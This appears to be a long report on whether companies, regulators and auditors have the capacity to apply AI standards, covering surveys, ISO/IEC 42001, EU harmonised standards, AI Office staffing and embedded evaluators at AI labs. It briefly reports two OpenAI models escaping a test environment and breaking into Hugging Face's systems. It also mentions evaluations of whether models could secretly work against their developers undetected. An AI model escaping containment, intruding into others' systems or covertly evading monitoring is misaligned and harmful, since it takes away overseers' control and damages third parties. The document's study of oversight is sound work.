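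Only about 20% of the executives said they had too few people with skills in AI security, reducing technical risks, law or governance, and 32% said so about designing AI around its users. If the rest were right, many companies had enough specialists but still hadn't finished most of their safeguards. The executives may also not have known how much work the safeguards would take. For example, someone who has never tried to test a ranking tool for bias can easily think that two data scientists are enough.

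Some companies may also have thought the work was not theirs. Of the organisations surveyed, 88% believed that the developers of generative AI models, not the users, were responsible for reducing the technology's risks. This is partly reasonable, since only the developer can retrain a model, but the developer can't tell a recruitment agency's staff when to overrule the ranking tool. In the same survey, 72% said employees and users were critical in spotting problems such as invented answers and data leaks, yet few companies gave their staff continuing training in this.

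The survey is now almost three years old. Many of these companies have since adopted AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and safeguards that executives called complete in early 2024 may not cover these agents. Companies have also had time to finish the safeguards they were still building.

### What small companies report

Small companies seem to have the opposite problem. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, commissions a monthly survey of at least 400 owners and managers of small and medium-sized businesses, weighted to match the country's mix of industries, states and company sizes. Leaver (2026) reports in *AI adoption insights* that about 43% of the businesses used AI to some extent from December 2025 to February 2026. The most common safeguard was checking the AI's output before it affected customers, which about half of the businesses using AI did.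 Far fewer told customers about their AI use or had a formal way for customers to complain about it.

Leaver describes this as practice running ahead of policy. In a company of five people, the owner may read everything the AI drafts before sending it out. That is a decent control, but an auditor looking for documents would find no record of it. Unrecorded work like this plausibly explains some of the apparent shortfall at small companies. A large company with an ethics board but only a third of its safeguards in place has a more serious gap.

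The other half of the businesses using AI don't check its output, which is more worrying. Checking costs little and needs no specialist, so lack of money is a poor explanation for not doing it. Some of these businesses may not need to check, because they use AI only for internal notes or to analyse their own sales. Others are probably sending customers text that nobody has read, but the survey's categories are too broad to show how many.

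Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle to using AI at all. In the same survey, 19% of businesses said they did not know how to use AI in their business, so it would be unrealistic to expect them to know how to map and measure its risks. About 65% of the businesses that had not adopted AI distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep people in control of their processes. Caution about AI therefore seems fairly common, even among businesses that have not read a safety standard.

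### What happens inside the teams

For *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 practitioners, mostly in companies with agile software teams, which release their work in cycles of two or three weeks. The interviews show how the standards look to the people who have to apply them, which a survey of owners and executives does not. The researchers argue that managers can work with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but that the difficulty arises in the teams below them. For example, a manager can require a record of risks, but the team still has to decide whether to keep it in its usual task list or in a separate document, and who updates it.

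They wrote a guideline of 12 short items to help teams follow the EU's AI Act and asked the participants to rate how understandable, relevant and feasible each item was, from 1 to 5. Having people regularly review the output of AI systems got a median of 5 for feasibility. Documenting how AI had influenced a piece of work got a median of 3, as did using the team's regular review meetings to discuss changes in regulation. One participant said the items would work only if they "become part of daily work".

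This fits the Australian results quite well, although the two studies covered different people and different questions. In both, checking AI output was easier than recording and disclosing the use of AI, probably because people already check each other's work. Teams with established routines for reviewing and documenting software also found it easier to add AI to those routines, as we would expect from Cohen and Levinthal's theory.

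Participants in regulated industries knew more about the rules but did not find the guideline any easier to follow. Schrader and colleagues write that regulation "builds awareness but not capacity". It mattered more whether the compliance department and the developers were already used to working together. Similarly, in the 1,000-company survey, companies more exposed to regulation scored lower on both organisation and operation. Strict regulators may also have taught those companies to judge themselves more harshly, which would lower their scores even if their practices were no different.

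Eight of the 11 participants raised the question of who was responsible for AI compliance. They rejected giving all of it to one person, such as the product manager or a compliance officer, but without a named person the work easily falls to nobody. They disagreed about whether small teams would find the guideline harder, because they have fewer established procedures, or easier, because they are closer to the work.

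Eleven people are too few to establish these patterns, which the researchers present as working hypotheses. They recruited many of the participants through their own professional contacts, and one researcher coded all the interviews. In an earlier study of three German organisations, they found that employees got around company AI policies to keep up their pace, a clear case of decoupling between policy and practice. Managers there could still have sincerely reported in a survey that they had an AI policy.

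Some organisations have trouble even before a team gets involved. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) studied what the Act means for organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They argue that some compliance guidance starts too late, because it seems to assume that an organisation already has a list of its AI systems and can get the documents needed to classify them. Anyone using the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 needs the same list. It should include AI that employees use through a website and AI that a supplier has added to ordinary office software, both of which are easy to miss.

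Okoro and Radeljić worked from laws, official documents and invented business scenarios. They did not survey companies, so their study does not show how many African organisations lack such a list, but it does show where the work can stall. In one scenario, a multinational's headquarters chooses an AI system and tells its African subsidiary to use it. The subsidiary may have competent staff and a good policy but no access to the test results or the record of changes. In another, a bank cannot get the information because its supplier treats it as a trade secret.

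More staff would not solve either problem. The two researchers suggest that the bank can demand better terms, limit what it uses the system for or formally accept the remaining risk. A very large customer might get the documents by threatening to leave, but a small lender with the same supplier would probably have to accept the risk or do without the system.

### Why companies overstate their progress

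Surveys like these usually make companies look better than they are. Executives want to give a respectable answer, and companies with something to report are more likely to respond. Reuel and colleagues list both effects among the weaknesses of their survey. They kept the answers anonymous, which reduces the incentive to impress the researchers, but executives can also be honestly mistaken, because after approving a policy they hear about it mainly when something goes wrong.

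Small distortions in a survey can add up to a large error. Suppose that 30% of companies test their AI for bias, and that these companies are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey. Then 46% of the respondents will be companies that test. If one in ten of the other respondents also says that it tests, because somebody once ran a quick check or a supplier promised to do it, the survey result will be about 52%. That is more than 20 percentage points too high, even if nobody lied.

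The wording of a question also matters. A company that wrote a process for assessing AI risks last year and has never used it can still answer yes to "Do you have a process for assessing AI risks?" It would find it harder to answer if asked for the date of its last assessment and what changed as a result. Researchers could also put the same question to an executive and a developer at the same company. A large difference between their answers would be good evidence of decoupling.

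Companies can also under-report their safeguards. An engineer may test a system thoroughly without telling the executive who fills in the questionnaire, and a small business owner may not think of reading a draft before sending it as a "safeguard". This probably matters most in companies without formal procedures. Over-reporting is more likely than under-reporting in the large companies that Reuel and colleagues surveyed, where most executives described fairly advanced governance.

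### What a certificate covers

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence than a questionnaire, because an outsider has looked at the company's documents and records. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have one, according to CEPA. The certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing AI risks, but not that its AI systems give accurate answers or can't be misused.

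This limit exists because the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and the auditor checks whether it applies them consistently. The recruitment agency could decide to accept a ranking tool that rejects a few good applicants out of every hundred, record its reasons, monitor the number and pass its audit. Another agency might have a more accurate tool and fail because it kept no records. A good process makes it more likely that someone will notice a dangerous system, but how much more likely is unknown.

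Savini says that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, unlike those for other certifications, look closely at the AI systems as well as the management system around them. But she also says that the certificate does not certify the product or service. An auditor may examine how a company tested its model and decide that the testing followed a sensible plan, without repeating the tests.

Companies' announcements often blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a product. In February 2026 the software company Perforce (2026) announced that "several AI products and features" had obtained ISO 42001 certification, and listed seven of them, including a tool that draws diagrams. More accurately, Perforce has a certified management system that covers those products. A customer who read the announcement quickly could well think that an outside expert had tested the diagram tool and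 found it safe.

The certificate may also cover only part of a company. CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations. Within that scope, the company may have excluded some of the 38 controls, and the certificate does not show which. Tesseract Academy suggests that customers ask for the certificate number, the certifier's name, the date the certifier was accredited for this particular standard, and the Statement of Applicability or at least the list of exclusions.

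Even with all of these, a customer would know only how the supplier manages AI. To find out whether a ranking tool treats older applicants fairly, the agency would have to see the supplier's test results or run its own test on applicants like the ones it gets.

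## Do regulators have the staff and technical means to use the standards?

A supplier can withhold its test results from a customer but usually not from a regulator. In the EU, national authorities can demand documents and datasets from the provider of a high-risk AI system and, under certain conditions, the system's source code (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The authority then needs staff who can judge whether the tests were any good.

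### What a regulator does with a standard

Regulators use voluntary standards in four main ways, and some take much more skill than others.

| Use | What the regulator's staff must be able to judge | What they need access to |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending the standard in guidance | Whether it suits the companies they regulate | The text |
| Accepting it as evidence of compliance with a law | Whether a company's records reflect real work | The company's documents, logs and employees |
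| Giving legal protection to those who follow it | Whether it covers everything the law requires | Drafts, before the protection begins |
| Testing AI systems against it | Which tests to run and what the results mean | The system itself, test data and computers |

One well-read official can write guidance for thousands of companies, so even a small regulator has enough staff to recommend a standard. But recommending a standard doesn't show the regulator whether anyone follows it.

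Regulators need more expertise when they accept a standard as evidence of compliance. For example, companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An official who reads a signatory's safety report has to know what a thorough report would contain to notice which tests the company left out.

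When following a standard gives companies legal protection, officials do most of their work at the start, because they have to judge the standard before any company relies on it. If they miss a gap, every company that follows the text could be protected despite it. Testing costs the most, because testing a frontier model requires engineers, a great deal of computing power and a secure place to work.

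### How the EU makes a harmonised standard

The EU gives legal protection through harmonised standards. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how it makes them:

1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, a formal request. It names the parts of the law that need standards and sets deadlines. For the AI Act, the Commission did this in May 2023, a year before the text of the Act was final.
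2. Working groups of their joint committee, JTC 21, write a draft. The verbs have fixed meanings, so "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.
3. The drafters add an annex that matches each requirement to the legal provision it supports. Consultants whom the Commission appoints check whether the match is sound.
4. The national standards bodies comment on the draft and vote.
5. The Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

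Only the citation has legal effect. Once a standard is cited, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The company no longer has to defend every detail of its own method, and officials can compare evidence that companies present in the same form. Authorities can still find that a company has broken the law, but they need a reason to doubt the presumption.

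EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, was the first standard to get this far for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the citation to 14 October 2026.

BSI, which sells the British edition of EN 18286, advertises the standard as providing a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This claim is too broad, because the presumption covers only the provisions that a standard supports. The supplier of a tool that ranks job applicants could follow EN 18286 fully and still have to show by other means that the tool is accurate enough.

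### Why the standards came late, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. Part of the reason is technical. A standard needs a test that gives similar results in two laboratories, but the same AI model can give different answers to the same question, as Bisconti and Galisai point out. Developers also update their models often, so a test result can soon be out of date.

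A general AI standard also cannot set one accuracy threshold for every use, because a miss rate that is acceptable in software for moderating online posts would be unacceptable in a tool for medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai want sector-specific standards to set the thresholds. Until those exist, officials will have to decide what is accurate enough, even with a finished general standard.

Just Security also blames standards bodies' lack of resources, industry participants' incentive to keep requirements loose, and the shortage of people who understand both the law and the engineering. Gardhouse and colleagues add that most members of JTC 21 come from industry.

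The technical cause was probably important, though it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. The first standard to reach the Official Journal deals with an organisation's procedures, and the drafters could learn from decades of quality standards for that, but they had no such model for measuring the robustness of an AI system. Outsiders may be able to judge the other causes more easily if the committees become more open. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

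The delay left companies preparing for their duties without the promised standards. White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that some European organisations at a 2026 standards conference argued that they could not comply effectively without them. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, said that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good", a complaint that would apply even if the standards were on time.

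The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The supplier of the ranking tool therefore gained 16 months, but the core duties are the same, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

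The Commission first proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The final law has fixed dates instead. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply with the duties and officials will have to enforce them without the standards.

Officials also need to know which systems are high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. The Commission should have published guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its draft came out on 19 May. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* partly attributes the delay to member states' trouble appointing enforcers. A shortage of regulators can therefore delay the guidance companies need as well as inspections.

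### The EU's AI Office

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 employees, according to a reply the Commission's Henna Virkkunen gave the European Parliament, quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That meets the target of 140 cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, but many of these employees don't work on enforcement. One of the office's six units, for example, promotes "AI for Societal Good".

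The two units that do most of the enforcement have 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI safety unit, evaluates the most advanced models. The Next Web counted 36 people in the safety unit in July, while Virkkunen reported more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds.

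The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two enforcement units in 2027. Even if all 40 went to the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people.

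These targets are expert opinions, and people who spent months writing a code naturally want it enforced. But five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, raised the same concern in May 2026. They wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not seem "aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, a non-profit evaluator that has 30 employees and focuses on what AI models can do when they act on their own. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR develops new tests, while a regulator can use existing ones. But the AI Office also has to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and read companies' safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports.

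Pay makes it harder to hire the right people. For senior technical staff, Gardhouse and colleagues found these annual base salaries:

| Employer | Base salary in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, and sometimes over 724,000 |

The company figures leave out shares, which would widen the pay gap. EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap somewhat. Even so, the highest-paid technical expert at the AI Office has a lower base salary than the lowest-paid one at the British institute, and no government expects to match OpenAI's pay.

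Slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities have also held up recruitment, though the office has still found some good people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024, and that the safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Panel members can advise on a difficult test, but they cannot replace employees who work on a case every day.

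The office's specialists also need computing power to test frontier models, and the office has not made clear where it will get it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that commercial cloud services could be a problem for tests that involve sensitive data. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. This happened before August, while the office still had no power to compel access.

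The office first used its new powers to ask for documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. The office sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. In the other, it asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models after release.

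The first set suits a small office, because a lawyer can confirm in minutes that a company has published no summary. Assessing the answers to the second set will take much more skill. If those answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation, and it would then need the engineers and computers.

Hiring more staff would not solve every problem regulators face. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the case was also legally unclear, because the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If the exemption applies, having more inspectors would not have given regulators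 any more right to intervene.

### National authorities in the EU

National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, including most hiring tools. Governments had until August 2025 to name these authorities. Fifteen months later, 16 of the 27 EU governments had not done so properly, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report of a Politico story. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no designated authority, and ten other countries had made only provisional decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late governments.

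A lack of money is unlikely to explain Austria and Belgium's delay in naming an authority, since both countries are rich and naming one costs almost nothing. Each government may have disagreed internally about which body to choose, or had more urgent business.

Paying for an authority is harder than naming one. In May 2025, PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* quoted Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, as saying that "most member states are almost broke". He added that governments were losing AI specialists to companies and needed "some real experts, in order to understand what companies are telling them". There seems to be no EU-wide list of the authorities' budgets, so it is unclear whether all 11 countries that met their obligation to name an authority have given it any money.

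Germany is among the better prepared countries. It has chosen its Federal Network Agency as the central authority and its financial regulator, BaFin, to cover banks and insurers, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). A draft law from September 2025 provided for the equivalent of 100 full-time staff at the central authority. Not all of them would inspect AI systems, because such authorities also have to advise companies and run a "sandbox" where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

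The same law is a much greater burden for a small country. Croatia has less than a twentieth of Germany's population, so an authority of the same relative size would have about five employees. The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, from border control to education. Five people could not include a specialist in each area, and they would have to understand the same standards as their German counterparts.

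A small authority can draw on the expertise of other regulators. If a hospital's diagnostic tool missed tumours, Croatia's AI officials could check the test records while its medical regulator judged how many misses were too many. Bisconti and Galisai recommend such cooperation, along with training across fields, because authorities need to interpret both general and sector-specific standards. They warn that otherwise each authority may assume the other is responsible. Small countries could also rely on findings from larger ones, but a tool that works well in German hospitals may work less well on Croatian patient records.

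### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has made its existing regulators responsible for overseeing AI. According to AI Central's blog post *Passing The Buck*, the government asked 19 of them in January 2026 to publish plans for dealing with AI, and none of the 37 bills it announced in May was about AI. The 19 include the regulators for finance, broadcasting and data protection.

An advantage of this approach is that a financial regulator, for example, already knows how being wrongly refused a loan affects people, so it is well placed to set the thresholds that general standards leave open. But all 19 regulators need at least a few people who understand AI, and they compete with each other and with companies to hire them.

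Much of the UK government's technical expertise is at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the institute pays better than the EU's AI Office and has priority access to national supercomputers. But it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over or withdraw a model. The AI Office can order both, but has fewer resources for determining when to do so.

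In the United States, NIST writes standards but does not enforce them. Jurnalul, a Romanian newspaper, reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed about 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, including evaluations of unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to let the center test their models, and OpenAI had given it GPT-5.5 before release.

The number is encouraging, but an evaluation could be a few days of standard tests or months of specialist work, so it doesn't resolve the doubts that the people planning the companies' standards authority have about the centre's resources. The centre's position is also insecure. A draft bill from June 2026 would have written the centre into law, but according to AI Central, the sponsors never formally introduced it. The White House's AI plan, published in March, ruled out a new federal agency to regulate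 AI.

States have also passed laws. California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, lets the attorney general sue companies that break the rules and requires serious incidents to be reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These jobs mostly involve reading what companies write, so neither agency needs to run a model. Lawyers can see when a framework is missing or a company has ignored a clear promise, but they would need technical help to recognise when the promised tests are too weak to find anything.

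A proposed ballot initiative gives some idea of what closer supervision would cost. It would create a California AI Safety Commission that could review companies' plans, carry out investigations, certify independent evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a system's capabilities. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the measure would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly from fees on the companies. The commission would have to hire and retain technical experts, and the state's justice department and courts would have more work.

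The estimate is rough, partly because nobody knows how many companies the commission would regulate. But if each employee cost $300,000 a year, including office and equipment, $30 million would pay for 100 people, as many as the code's drafters wanted for the EU's safety unit. That is a small sum for a state as rich as California and a tiny one for the companies, but a country like Croatia would find it hard to justify.

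### When providers set the standard by default

Just Security argues that when public bodies fail to specify what a law requires, the companies they regulate end up doing so. A law may require an AI system to be accurate and fair but leave the details to a standard that does not exist yet. The provider still has to certify its system, so it chooses and documents its own tests and thresholds. When a case eventually reaches court, the judge has to rely mainly on providers' documents for a definition of "accurate".

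Suppose the supplier of a tool that ranks applicants decides that men may pass at a rate five percentage points higher than equally qualified women. It records this figure, and three competitors copy it. If a rejected applicant then sues, the supplier's expert witness can truthfully say that five points is normal in the industry, even though no official ever decided that it was fair.

One of Just Security's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to detect fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so nothing outside the authority forced it to correct the system early. A standard might have helped, but only if someone had measured the errors and had the power to act on them. Independent supervision was especially important because the tax authority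 was part of the government.

American employment law is an example of how a specification helps. Title VII, the federal ban on discrimination at work, does not explain how to prove that a hiring test is fair. Federal agencies filled the gap in 1978 with guidelines on comparing pass rates between groups and on showing that a test predicts job performance. The agencies had paper tests in mind, and according to Just Security, the guidelines fit AI tools poorly. This is only partly convincing. An official can compare the pass rates of men and women in the same way whether a person or an AI tool marks the test, but it is harder to show that the tool predicts job performance if the supplier changes the model every month.

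Just Security proposes that, under any rule, a regulator should be able to compare a company's conduct with something other than the company's own choices. EN 18286 partly meets this test, since an inspector can check whether the required procedures exist. ISO/IEC 42001 does less well because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The EU's code of practice lets companies choose their own measures but also refers to the "state of the art". Officials who follow the research closely can use that phrase to reject an outdated test, but others will probably have to accept the company's word for what is up to date.

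Providers that define their own duties risk having a court later reject their definition. Just Security acknowledges this risk but says the arrangement still favours providers. It recommends that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together, instead of one group reviewing the other's finished text. This would cost little compared with building a test laboratory, but it would require some of the people regulators already find hard to hire.

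### Relying on other people's tests

Few people expect regulators to repeat every test a developer has run, which would be wasteful. Drug regulators mostly review trials that pharmaceutical companies have paid for. Under the AI Act, companies likewise usually assess their own systems, and only some need an outside assessor. An authority of modest size could then check the records, investigate complaints and repeat a few tests itself. A separate problem is that there may be too few competent outside assessors. According to Lawfare, even fewer people are qualified to evaluate frontier models independently than work in the AI Office's unit.

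This defence of small regulators is sound up to a point, but it justifies a smaller staff much more than a less skilled one. At a minimum, someone has to know which tests a careful company would have run, because a report won't list the missing ones. That person should also be able to recognise when a test was too easy, or when the model was given poor software or too few attempts. If an outside assessor signed the report, officials also need to find out who chose and paid the assessor, and what the company let the assessor see.

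Officials also need some statistics. Suppose a supplier reports that its tool wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants. An official runs the tool on 100 suitable applicants, and it rejects nine. If the true rate is 5%, a result at least this bad will occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the official has a reason to test more applicants but no proof that the supplier was wrong. If the tool wrongly rejected 90 out of 1,000, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The official would then have to check whether the applicants in the two tests were similar before accusing the supplier.

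Better standards could make these checks faster. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring providers to supply a ready-made software environment in which outsiders can rerun the tests, and to report how much the results vary between runs. One competent engineer could then check a hiring tool in days instead of spending weeks rebuilding the supplier's set-up. Even Croatia's hypothetical team of five could include one such engineer, if it could recruit someone at a government salary.

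To judge whether a company has properly tested a frontier model's ability to help make biological weapons, a regulator needs a biologist who understands the danger and an engineer who knows how to get the best performance out of a model. They must be able to use the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and to keep their findings secret. A few dozen people could probably review the work of the handful of frontier companies if those companies cooperated and released new models slowly. If releases were frequent or a company disputed every finding, the same team would have to leave some models unchecked.

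## Are there enough qualified auditors and evaluators?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that each company should have four layers of control:

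1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

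The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and doesn't specify what auditors must test. It also doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still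 voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the one for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for settling the standards they will check.

On 6 December, neither deadline had passed. Anthropic had let in staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, in October. OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups in November, partly to support its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The other four companies do not seem to have named an auditor yet.

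### Who could do the work

Certification companies such as BSI and DNV already audit management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for these auditors. Each auditor needs the equivalent of a university education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Auditors must also have recently completed at least ten days of auditing or three audits of management systems.

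The leader of an audit team should have learned from someone who has carried out three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone had done that many when the rules came out in July 2025, so experience with the older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, counts instead until the end of 2027. There seems to be no public count of qualified auditors, but ISO/IEC 27001 is so widely used that certifiers can draw on many people who need only some extra training and a year of AI experience.

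One year is probably enough for checking whether a company keeps its list of risks up to date, but it is not enough for judging whether a test of a model's skill at designing pathogens measured the full extent of that skill. Certifiers are therefore a realistic choice for a recruitment agency that wants a certificate, but a poor one for checking a frontier developer's technical controls.

Notified bodies are organisations that EU governments approve to check products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, they will mostly check AI in products such as medical devices, plus some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. They do not check general-purpose models. A reliable count of the bodies approved for AI is hard to find, and governments that were late in naming their AI authorities are probably late with these approvals too. Manufacturers pay the bodies that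 check their products. The bodies can ask for technical documents and test results, but experts told Renda and colleagues that they seldom examine medical software in detail. The Digital Omnibus has given them more time to prepare.

Accounting firms have by far the most staff. The four largest employ more than a million people between them, and they know how to sample records, question managers and report to a board. An accounting firm could check within weeks whether a company's safety committee met, whether it saw the reports it should have, and whether anyone followed up on its decisions. The firm would need to use outside specialists, or buy a company that employs them, to find out whether the reports were right. The consultancy Accenture already works this way, and its AI business, Faculty, plans to test models for Anthropic.

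Specialist evaluators have the technical knowledge but very few staff. METR has about 30 employees and until recently had no formal role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with AI companies as informal pilots and says it had no formal arrangements for access. Six of its staff now work inside Anthropic with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

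| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
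| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Finding out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, in six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

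These arrangements cover much less of OpenAI than of Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for evaluations of this kind and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

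The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is a little too harsh, since Apollo Research will test whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. But nobody on the list is assigned to check each of OpenAI's safety promises, which is closer to what most people mean by an audit.

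### Why specialists are so scarce

A frontier audit needs people with the same skills as the developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Auditors who check only the riskiest controls need fewer kinds of expertise, but they still need specialists in cyberattacks, biology and model training.

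AI developers want to hire the same people as auditors do. Under the Accord's deadlines, six companies are each supposed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the same day, so the companies and their auditors may be bidding against each other. METR pays well for a non-profit, but generally less than the leading companies do. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says the reason is that "the AI universe is a very small one" (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*).

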